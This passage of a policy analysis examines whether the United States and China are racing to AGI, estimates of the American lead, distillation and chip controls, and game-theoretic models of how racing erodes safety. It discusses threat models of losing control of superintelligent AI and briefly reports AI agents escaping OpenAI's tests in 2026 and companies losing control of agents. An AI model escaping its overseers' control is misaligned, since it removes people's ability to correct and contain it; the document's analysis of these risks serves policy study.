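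Moreover, both cases were about a company's rights, and neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI to watch Americans in bulk. Anthropic knew what the government had done to it because Trump and Hegseth had announced it on social media. People under surveillance would find it much harder to sue than Anthropic did. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another secret surveillance programme because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications.

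## Whether there is a race and what leading it would give

The premises that very powerful AI is coming soon (step 1) and that whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage (step 4) make a strong case for hurrying if China is trying to reach AGI before the United States does. If it isn't, American companies are mostly hurrying because of one another.

### Whether China is trying to reach AGI first

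Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge and wrote the 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, accepts that China and the United States are rivals in AI but thinks the contest to reach AGI first began as a largely Western story. In an article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that the real race is among American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* similarly criticizes the congressional commission that called for an AGI Manhattan Project in 2024, describing the commission's evidence as "threadbare".

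Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke rely mainly on what Chinese leaders have told their own officials to do. Most of the influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a large state project to build it. Instead, the leadership was promoting adoption through AI+, a programme that encourages firms to use AI, as part of an effort to move the economy away from cheap exports. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, similarly told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and government services, though the army and security agencies had long wanted AI too.

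Spending also suggests that China is not sprinting to lead in AI. Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?* reports an estimate that the largest Chinese internet companies would spend only 15 to 20 per cent as much on AI infrastructure in 2026 as their American counterparts. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times higher in the United States than in China. That ratio exaggerates the difference because it leaves out Chinese state funds, which put roughly $185 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. But that money was spread over more than two decades and many kinds of firm, whereas a government in a sprint would concentrate its spending.

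Beijing's handling of chips is even harder to reconcile with a sprint to AGI. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off buying it, to protect domestic chipmakers. If the Chinese government expected AGI within a few years and thought the first to build it would dominate the world, it would surely have let them buy the chips.

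The evidence on the other side comes mostly from the laboratories. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's primary objective. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, and Tang Jie of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. These are public boasts by people who need investors, but so are many of the American statements that people cite as proof of a race.

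Official attitudes in China may also be changing. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave what ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* called his biggest speech on AI so far, and in September the standards committee under China's internet regulator warned that AI was starting to improve itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before the speech and the warning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who agree with them, add that researchers still move between China and the United States and that many leading models have open weights. They would expect neither in a real race. But researchers could stop moving and developers could stop releasing weights soon after China's leadership came to believe that AGI was near.

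Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy that fits most of this evidence. In this account, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it accepts having models a year or two behind the American ones, uses copying and smuggling to keep the gap from growing, and tries to win by putting AI to use faster. So the "someone" in step 1 is, for now, an American company. But a fast follower could in principle keep going when the leader stops, which is a concern for anyone who wants to slow down.

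### What a lead could mean

A country could lead in AI by having the best models, using AI more widely, putting it to better military use, or having more influence over the rules and habits that other countries adopt. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that Dario Amodei warns of a Chinese "lead in AI" without saying which of these he means. He points out that the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, schools and hospitals.

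Adopting AI depends much less on the best chips than building models does. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that the restrictions of November 2026 alarmed companies that train models but had little effect on those that build products with them. McGee argues in *China's Robots vs. America's Chatbots* that Chinese companies are gaining more from "good enough" AI in manufacturing, where they are already strong, than American companies will gain from pursuing superintelligence. He may underrate how quickly a much better model would spread through an economy. Anthropic considers model quality the most important front in the contest, but it partly agrees with McGee, saying that China could make up for weaker models by adopting and exporting AI faster.

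Anthropic also claims that a government could field a new military ability "in weeks, not years". That is believable for hacking, where a model that finds flaws in software is itself most of the weapon. It is less believable for anything that has to be built or that commanders have to trust. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon took 18 months for vetting alone. Bauschard points out that drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and trained units. Proponents have a good answer to him. China is strong in manufacturing, so it might well have the better drone force if its models were as good as American ones. On this view, the United States needs better software to offset China's factories.

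Anthropic's claim that the leader in AI will set the norms is the weakest of the four. Chinese companies are in second place, yet Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that they set the standard for open-weight models and prompted American companies, including OpenAI, to rethink their policies on releasing weights. In Anthropic's own pessimistic scenario, Beijing gains influence over poorer countries by selling them cheap data centres and second-tier models. That influence comes from having customers, and a country can win customers without having the best model.

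### From a better model to domination

Step 4 needs more than any of these advantages, because the winner is safe for good only if its lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori and colleagues set out how proponents think this would happen. AI systems take over AI research, and the leader pulls further ahead because it has the best ones. It uses them to develop weapons such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's forces, and missile defences good enough to make nuclear retaliation fail. It can then stop every other AI programme, by threat or by attack, and nobody can catch up again. Some proponents hope to avoid an attack. Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win, promising not to interfere in China's affairs if China accepted limits on the technology.

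The size of the lead depends heavily on the first stage. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its AI takes over the research, and progress then becomes ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made 70 months' worth of progress at the old speed, or almost six years. If progress only doubles in speed, the leader has made 14 months' worth, which is still an advantage but far less than the two or three decades that Aschenbrenner credits for the victory in the Gulf War. Nobody yet knows which figure is closer, or whether a shortage of chips would limit the speed. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself thinks it plausible that AI could at some point let a leader make its advantage permanent.

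Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead would ever be enough to dominate a rival. They imagine AI capabilities as numbered levels. An army with level 30 AI might easily defeat one with level 15, but there may be no level at which it could dominate a rival just one level below. The best reply is that AI progress could accelerate enough to cover 15 levels in seven months.

They also argue that a rival could steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a common five-level scale of computer security, where level 5 would stop a determined attack by a major state. Theft would shorten the lead but not necessarily end it, because the rival would still need chips to run the model. A country with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies, and would have to steal again when the leader improved the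 model.

A rival that expected to lose might instead sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Bauschard cites a 2025 report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. A large lead could look to China like "a closing window". A proponent can answer that bombing a data centre in Texas would risk nuclear war, but that risk would deter Beijing only if it feared war more than permanent domination. A proponent can also answer that a rival might not recognise the decisive moment until it had passed, but a government that fears missing the moment has a reason to act early.

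Both sources also give reasons to doubt that the winner would still control its AI. Bauschard finds it odd that Amodei warns of systems escaping human control, yet treats the same systems as obedient tools when he discusses China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that speeding up development to gain a decisive lead also makes loss of control more likely. The best available reply is Aschenbrenner's, that a long lead leaves time for safety work. But speeding up would use up that time quickly, and several American companies lost control of much weaker agents in 2026.

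The United States is the only country that has ever had sole possession of a new and overwhelming weapon, as the world's only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. In those years it did not dominate the Soviet Union or keep Soviet power out of eastern Europe, partly because it had only about a dozen bombs as late as 1947. AI might be different, because software is easy to copy. But physical weapons AI designed would still have to be built, so even a very large lead in models might take years to become a lead in military power. Step 4 is possible, but it depends on an acceleration nobody has yet seen and on the winner being able to control what it has built.

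### How long the American lead is

The most widely used estimate of the US lead over China comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of a model's abilities. On average, Chinese models reach a given score on this index about seven months after American models do. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the current gap at six to seven months and says it could widen to nine.

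ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, adds two months to the gap that Epoch's dates show, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are the author's personal estimate.

The AI Index gives a very different impression, reporting that by March 2026 the best American model outperformed the best Chinese one by just 2.7 per cent and that the gap had effectively closed. This need not contradict Epoch. The percentage compares two models' scores on one day, and leading models often have similar scores even when one group took half a year longer to reach that level. The delay in months is more useful for deciding whether the United States has enough of a lead to slow down.

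The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has also estimated how far behind China would be on its own. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how models have improved with more computing power in the past, the institute calculates that Chinese models should be about 13 months behind. It estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observes. ChinaTalk thinks that following American work closely helps in other ways too, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without any of that help.

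| Estimate | American lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 7 months | When public models reach the same scores |
| ChinaTalk, allowing for unreleased models | About 9 months | Epoch's figure plus two months |
| Institute for Progress, without distillation | About 13 months | A 16-to-1 advantage in computing power |
| ChinaTalk, without any close following | 13 to 14 months | The observed gap plus what China gains from American work |

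The calculation assumes each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so 13 months works out to just over three months per doubling. Distillation's 6.5 months therefore equal two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Both the ratio and its conversion into months are uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage at only nine to one, which would be worth about ten months at the same rate. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, compared with about 11 months by the Institute's method. The estimate of what distillation is worth also has little direct evidence behind it and relies heavily on experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. The figure of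 13 to 14 months is a reasonable guess, but it is much less certain than the seven-month figure, which anyone can check against release dates.

### How Chinese laboratories stay close

ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides just behind the leader, where there is less wind. It calls the benefits of this position "drafting", and the largest is probably distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* notes that companies everywhere distil models for legitimate purposes, often to make a smaller and cheaper version. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

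Anthropic, a competitor, says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, mostly to learn software engineering. Moonshot, which Anthropic also accuses of distillation, says its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its design. But The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. The report relies on unnamed sources, but if it is right, the delay is good evidence that Z.ai had depended on American models.

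Chinese laboratories can benefit from following American ones without breaking any rules. Their researchers read what American researchers publish and can skip approaches that others have shown don't work. They can also save money by waiting. American laboratories pay heavily for new training data and for practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error, and suppliers often sell the same material more widely and cheaply a few months later.

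American chips also help China, and according to 80,000 Hours they will provide about two-thirds of its AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others, and rent more in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

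The United States moved to stop this in November 2026. A data centre abroad now needs an American licence to give Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. On the Institute's conversion, losing that third would add only about two months to the American lead. The six months in the headline therefore look optimistic, unless the rule also prevents a lot of future renting.

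Its effect will depend on enforcement, which ChinaTalk doubts, and on how well Chinese chips can replace the American ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's chips will provide only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power.

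Blocking distillation may work for less time than blocking chips. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that Chinese laboratories copy because China lacks a good training-data industry, and that building one is far easier than building advanced chipmaking machines. Safeguards against distillation are also incomplete. Anthropic says its own have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, the customer can still see its finished code and the steps it took to write it.

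### What an American slowdown would do to China

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. This assumes that China would continue at the same speed if the United States slowed down. If China's speed depends partly on American progress, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the United States could slow down by more than its lead without falling behind.

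ChinaTalk tests this with two versions of a slowdown. In the first, American companies limit the inputs to their research, such as computing power or the work they give to AI. ChinaTalk concludes that they would lose a good part of their lead but probably not all of it. If American companies halved the computing power they use to improve their models, their advantage would fall from 16:1 to 8:1, which on the Institute's conversion cuts the underlying lead from 13 months to about 10. If drafting still let Chinese companies make up half of that, their models would be about five months behind, compared with six or seven now.

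Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a deeper cut. They would cap this research at 15 per cent of a company's computing power, and they give an example of a company that now uses 64 per cent. A cut of that size would reduce the underlying lead to about six months and the visible one to about three. These estimates are rough, and they assume that American computing power keeps growing as fast as China's and that the law limits the share of it used for research. If the law instead fixed the total amount while China kept adding chips, the lead would keep shrinking for as long as the limit lasted.

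Parrack is more optimistic about this kind of slowdown because the chips would still exist. American companies could use them to serve customers or do safety research, then return them to developing new models if China came too close.

In ChinaTalk's second version, companies build models as fast as before but wait longer to release them. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it at once, and a Chinese company matches it in August. If the American company instead waits until July to release it, the Chinese company cannot start copying the model's answers until then and might match it the following February, which is about when it would have done so working alone. Customers would still see a seven-month gap, but the gap between what the two companies had built would have grown from seven months to 13.

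This is the better strategy for keeping the lead, but it does less for safety. The company can keep using the unreleased model to build the next one, so the most advanced AI develops as fast as ever. The strategy would also fail if only one company waited, because Chinese developers could copy another American model of similar quality. If every American company waited more than 13 or 14 months, a Chinese company might release a comparable model first.

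Parrack considers several other things that could overturn ChinaTalk's conclusion: China could combine all its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, export controls could fail, or the United States could misjudge the gap and lose its lead by accident. The gap would be easy to misjudge because Chinese companies don't have to register models they use only internally. Stolen models would also undo much of the benefit of a delayed release. The worst case for the United States would be to strictly limit the use of AI for research while a Chinese laboratory with no such limit found that AI could speed up its own research tenfold, which would make a small lead in models worth very little.

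These are all reasons to watch China closely during a slowdown, but they do not show that the United States cannot begin one. Chinese laboratories still rely heavily on American chips and models, so an American delay of a few months would probably shorten the United States' lead by less than that.

### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, kept hearing in Washington that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down. When she asked how far would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. The policies people favoured implied that a larger lead was always better, and Amodei has written that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible".

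She thinks the obstacle is partly psychological. The tests have consistently shown China to be behind, so people who fear losing look for advantages that the tests miss. One supposed advantage is talent, since several prominent researchers have returned to China. But of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. That figure leaves out people who never went to the United States, and 80,000 Hours reports that more of China's own graduates are staying. Qian's better evidence against a Chinese advantage in talent is that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones.

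China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power does not help a laboratory that lacks chips. Qian argues that China's surveillance gives it little advantage in training data, because laboratories in both countries learn mostly from the same, largely Western, internet, and recent gains come more from specialised data, which Chinese laboratories still have to buy. She concludes that talent, electricity and data would not let China overtake the United States during a slowdown. Her argument is persuasive for the next year or two, but electricity could matter a good deal more once China can make enough chips.

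Anthropic is an exception to her complaint because it names a figure. It wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it says would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. But it doesn't say how much of that lead American companies should use to slow down, so no one can tell from the target when the country is far enough ahead.

How large a lead should be depends on its purpose. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to advance the next one would fit within the present lead, even if China did not slow down. Two such waits a year would use up four to six months, so whether China also slowed down would soon matter. A lead meant to secure permanent military superiority has no obvious upper limit, because nobody knows how large it would have to be.

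ChinaTalk estimates that cutting China off from American models and methods would by itself bring the lead to 13 or 14 months, just inside Anthropic's range. The new chip rule and the safeguards against distillation may achieve part of that in 2027. Anthropic and others who want a larger lead before slowing down could say now how much of that lead they would then give up.

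## Whether moving first makes AI development more dangerous

Step 5 of the move-first argument is that moving first creates smaller dangers than it averts. Many of these dangers depend on how rivals react to each other, so researchers have studied them with game theory. Their models help show what someone has to believe for racing to make sense, though they can't predict what Beijing or OpenAI will do.

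### When racing pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whether or not its rival races. A treaty alone would not help, because even a country certain that its rival would obey it would gain by cheating.

This result holds only if racing alone is the best outcome, worth 4 to the country that races, compared with 3 if both hold back. But a country that hurries might lose control of its AI, or frighten its rival into attacking, even if the rival is not racing. Suppose these dangers make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one country.

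| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

The right choice now depends on what the rival is likely to do. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is more than one half. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Each country does best by matching what it expects the other to do, so both will race if each expects the other to race.

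Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a trust dilemma, by a different route. They first cut the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 to allow for catastrophes, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. They then cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, mainly because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Racing is now no better than restraint if the rival holds back, but still better if the rival races. Restraint becomes the better choice when the rival holds back only after they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect what cooperation and deterrence could achieve. A sceptic about cooperation with China could reject that increase. Even without it, restraint might come out ahead if the value of racing alone fully reflected the risk of accidents.

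*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also describes a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, and gives mutual restraint a much higher value. The threshold from this calculation depends on the numbers used.

| Payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Left behind | Restraint is better if the chance that the rival holds back is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-racing view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never better |
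| Illustration above | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, final version | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/9 |

Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work without perfect inspectors, since each side would need only moderate confidence in the other. But nobody has measured these payoffs, and their order shows that a threshold exists without showing where it is. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be far worse than a dangerous race could change the 0 in the illustration to −10, and restraint would then require more than a 91 per cent chance that China would hold back. Someone who thinks a race would probably end in human extinction could set mutual racing as low as being left behind, and restraint would then be at least as good as racing whatever China did. Disagreements about racing are often about which of these two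 disasters is worse or more likely.

A government could knowingly risk everyone's survival to stop a rival from building superintelligence first. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination no better than extinction, they will build it.

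Racing also affects how likely the rival is to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an American race could convince Beijing that it had to race too, making the original fear come true. They take no position on what the United States should do if China were certain to race regardless. Signs that China is not racing towards AGI therefore favour restraint for now. In the table, each country also chooses only once, without seeing the other's choice. In practice the United States could slow down, watch China for a few months and speed up again, so it would be unlikely to go from leading to being dominated in one move.

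### How competitors give up safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model how much safety competitors give up once they are racing. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, every team suffers a disaster.

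A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a competitor's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 is equally happy for anyone to succeed, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a competitor's success as no better than a disaster.

A team that gives up a little safety slightly improves its chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. Each team keeps reducing safety until a further reduction would do it more harm than good. If there are *n* teams with a level of enmity *e* between them, skill ranges from 0 to *μ*, and no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, every team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A wider range of skill means more safety, because reducing safety is less likely to change who wins.

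The formulas for the other cases are longer. The table shows the chance of disaster they give when skill ranges from 0 to 2, as an illustration rather than a forecast.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

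Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a competitor is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, but it can reduce it if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

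Several American companies are competing with one another, although people who call for America to win usually picture only two competitors. The model by Armstrong and colleagues makes no distinction between teams from different countries, so a policy that speeds up four American companies could add more danger than the same policy would if there were only one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and sharing discoveries. Aschenbrenner's plan for a single government-led project would reduce the number of American teams, but it would also increase enmity if it alarmed China.

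In this model the team with the highest score always wins, but real research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A number called decisiveness sets how reliably the better performer wins. A state with a half-point lead, for example, wins about 62 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and more than 99 per cent if it is 10.

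More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to win them. This matters for step 4, since someone who says that a lead of a few months will settle the future of the world is describing a very decisive race, in which competitors have the most reason to cut corners.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the finding about knowledge. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close drop their precautions. In most races the first effect is larger, so it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. In very decisive races, knowing each other's capabilities is more dangerous. Public estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models could therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on how wide the gap is and how much people think it matters.

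In both models, competitors can only trade safety against speed. They can't sign a treaty, pass a law or stop halfway, and safety never helps them win. Real companies can lose customers after an accident, which gives them some reason to be careful even in a race. The models are more useful for understanding what makes a race more or less dangerous than for judging how dangerous the present one is.

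Two historical races support the idea that fear of a rival leads people to take risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that scientists on the Manhattan Project and in the Soviet biological weapons programme said a rival's potential to catch up had encouraged them to put performance before safety. In both cases the rival was doing much less than they feared. In 1942, Germany gave up trying to build an atomic bomb for use in the war. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union kept expanding its own. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

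The Manhattan Project also continued after Allied investigators had established, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat is the only physicist known to have left for that reason. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the German threat seriously, said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

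### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is dangerous. These beliefs are that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments behave rationally and understand this. If both are true, a race risks war, loss of control over AI and the end of liberal democracy.

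War is a danger because a rival that saw superintelligence coming might attack American data centres to stop it. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. China might not realise how much superintelligence matters, but then it would not be racing and the United States would not need to. The United States might keep its project secret, but such huge data centres would be hard to hide. Or China might not attack because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to spare any time for safety.

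The argument for moving first assumes that AI could give one country a decisive military advantage. If so, losing control of it would be both more harmful and more likely. AI that could defeat every army could also defeat the country that built it. And to provide such an advantage, AI would have to improve extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene. Methods of control that worked on one model might fail on a much stronger one a few weeks later, before anyone had found a replacement.

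Even if the United States kept control of its superintelligence, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, which would make abuses such as a coup much easier. A government that built the system quickly and in secret would also have given Congress, the courts and voters little chance to set limits on its use. Proponents of moving first who want to save democracy from China would be relying on a handful of people to give that power up.

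This argument is a problem for Aschenbrenner because the more decisive he expects the advantage to be, the greater all three dangers become. It is less of a problem for Anthropic, which expects a long contest with no definite end. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from an effort to preserve a general technological lead. Still, anyone who weakens step 4 to avoid the objection also weakens the reason for hurrying.

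### Three risks of an AI race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) shares the concerns about war and loss of control, but the third risk it identifies is that the United States might lose the race. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the paper partly develops that earlier argument rather than supporting it independently.

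The United States is ahead, which makes the risk of losing easy to overlook. If American talk of a race persuaded China to start sprinting towards AGI, that risk would grow because the United States would face a more determined competitor. It might well still win, given its advantage in computing power.

Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that China would start a preventive war. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be an extreme response to something that looked harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one country's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Governments' scepticism therefore makes war less likely for now, but also makes them less careful about losing control of AI.

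A race could also lead to war without anyone planning a preventive attack. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so both sides might overestimate their chances in a confrontation. Automated weapons and intelligence systems could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI might also help one side find the other's nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these detection methods, but a government that merely feared losing its deterrent might still be quicker to fire. These claims are difficult to test. AI could also help governments verify agreements and avoid misunderstandings.

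Nobody knows how likely loss of control is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. These researchers may not be good forecasters, and AI that seeks power might not succeed. But the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in 2026 at least showed that a leading company can lose control of a system for several days.

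Proponents of racing can reply that speed helps safety because researchers learn more about dangerous AI from advanced models than from weak ones, and advanced models may be able to do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument has some force, but point out that a race leaves less time to use each model for this research. If a new generation arrives every six months instead of every year, researchers have half as long to study the current one before something more dangerous replaces it. Extra computing power or AI labour could make up for the lost time, but competitors have a strong incentive to use both to build the next model.

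They also argue that much safety work is useful only if someone can act on it. Tests might show that a model is too dangerous to develop further, but they protect nobody if the company believes that stopping would let a rival win. Some precautions do not depend on technical research. Congress would need time to pass a law, and the United States and China to negotiate an agreement, however good their AI was.

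### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race is dangerous and wants the United States to get far enough ahead to slow down at the critical moment. Armstrong and colleagues give this idea some mathematical support. In their model, when everyone knows every team's skill, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to complete safety. The leader can be that cautious because the second team could overtake it only by cutting its own precautions so far that it would rather let the leader win.

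With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Doubling the lead to 0.6 cuts that chance to 40 per cent, and so does halving enmity with the lead unchanged. If a country doubles its lead by methods that also double enmity, it is no safer than before. This is a problem for a strategy that combines export controls with talk of military superiority. Advocates of the controls could reply that Beijing is already so hostile that the controls add little to enmity.

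The model also understates how hard it is for the leader to slow down. In the model, the leader gains nothing by winning by a large margin, so it spends its entire lead on safety. A real company can earn more money by staying further ahead, and a government may want the largest military advantage it can get. A company also has to consider its lead over its nearest competitor, which is usually another American company. Even if the United States were seven months ahead of China, Anthropic might not feel able to stop for seven months, because OpenAI might not stop.

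A very long lead may not be safe either if the country behind is desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, models when countries deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country behind is not very capable, that country uses a risky technology only if it catches up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the broader result, a larger gap reduces the danger when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A leader that wants to use its advantage for safety therefore has reason to reassure its rival as well.

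It could do so by sharing some of what it knows. *The IAEA Solution*, another GovAI paper, models a bargain in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both countries can have reason to keep the bargain, but when the rewards for being first are high, it works only for some sizes of lead. A lead can therefore help in negotiation, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but a larger lead isn't always better.

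Rendall and colleagues question his plan more directly. He assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. He also assumes that an American government would want to use its lead for safety work. They say the Trump administration has pursued dominance in AI but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. In September 2026 the White House agreed to set up an incident hotline with China and to encourage more cooperation, so its position is not fixed. But it is still a gamble to rely on a future president choosing to slow down when the country's advantage is greatest.

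### The race to the top

In response to the danger of a race, Anthropic argues that a careful company can improve its competitors' behaviour by taking part. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible and to make other companies want to copy them. Amodei says the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

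Amodei describes several ways this can happen. Competitors can use safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed reports about risk can help the public oversee the whole industry. Companies also compete for staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

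Amodei admits that this strategy involves a tension, because a company at the front has more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, despite many mistakes. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully.

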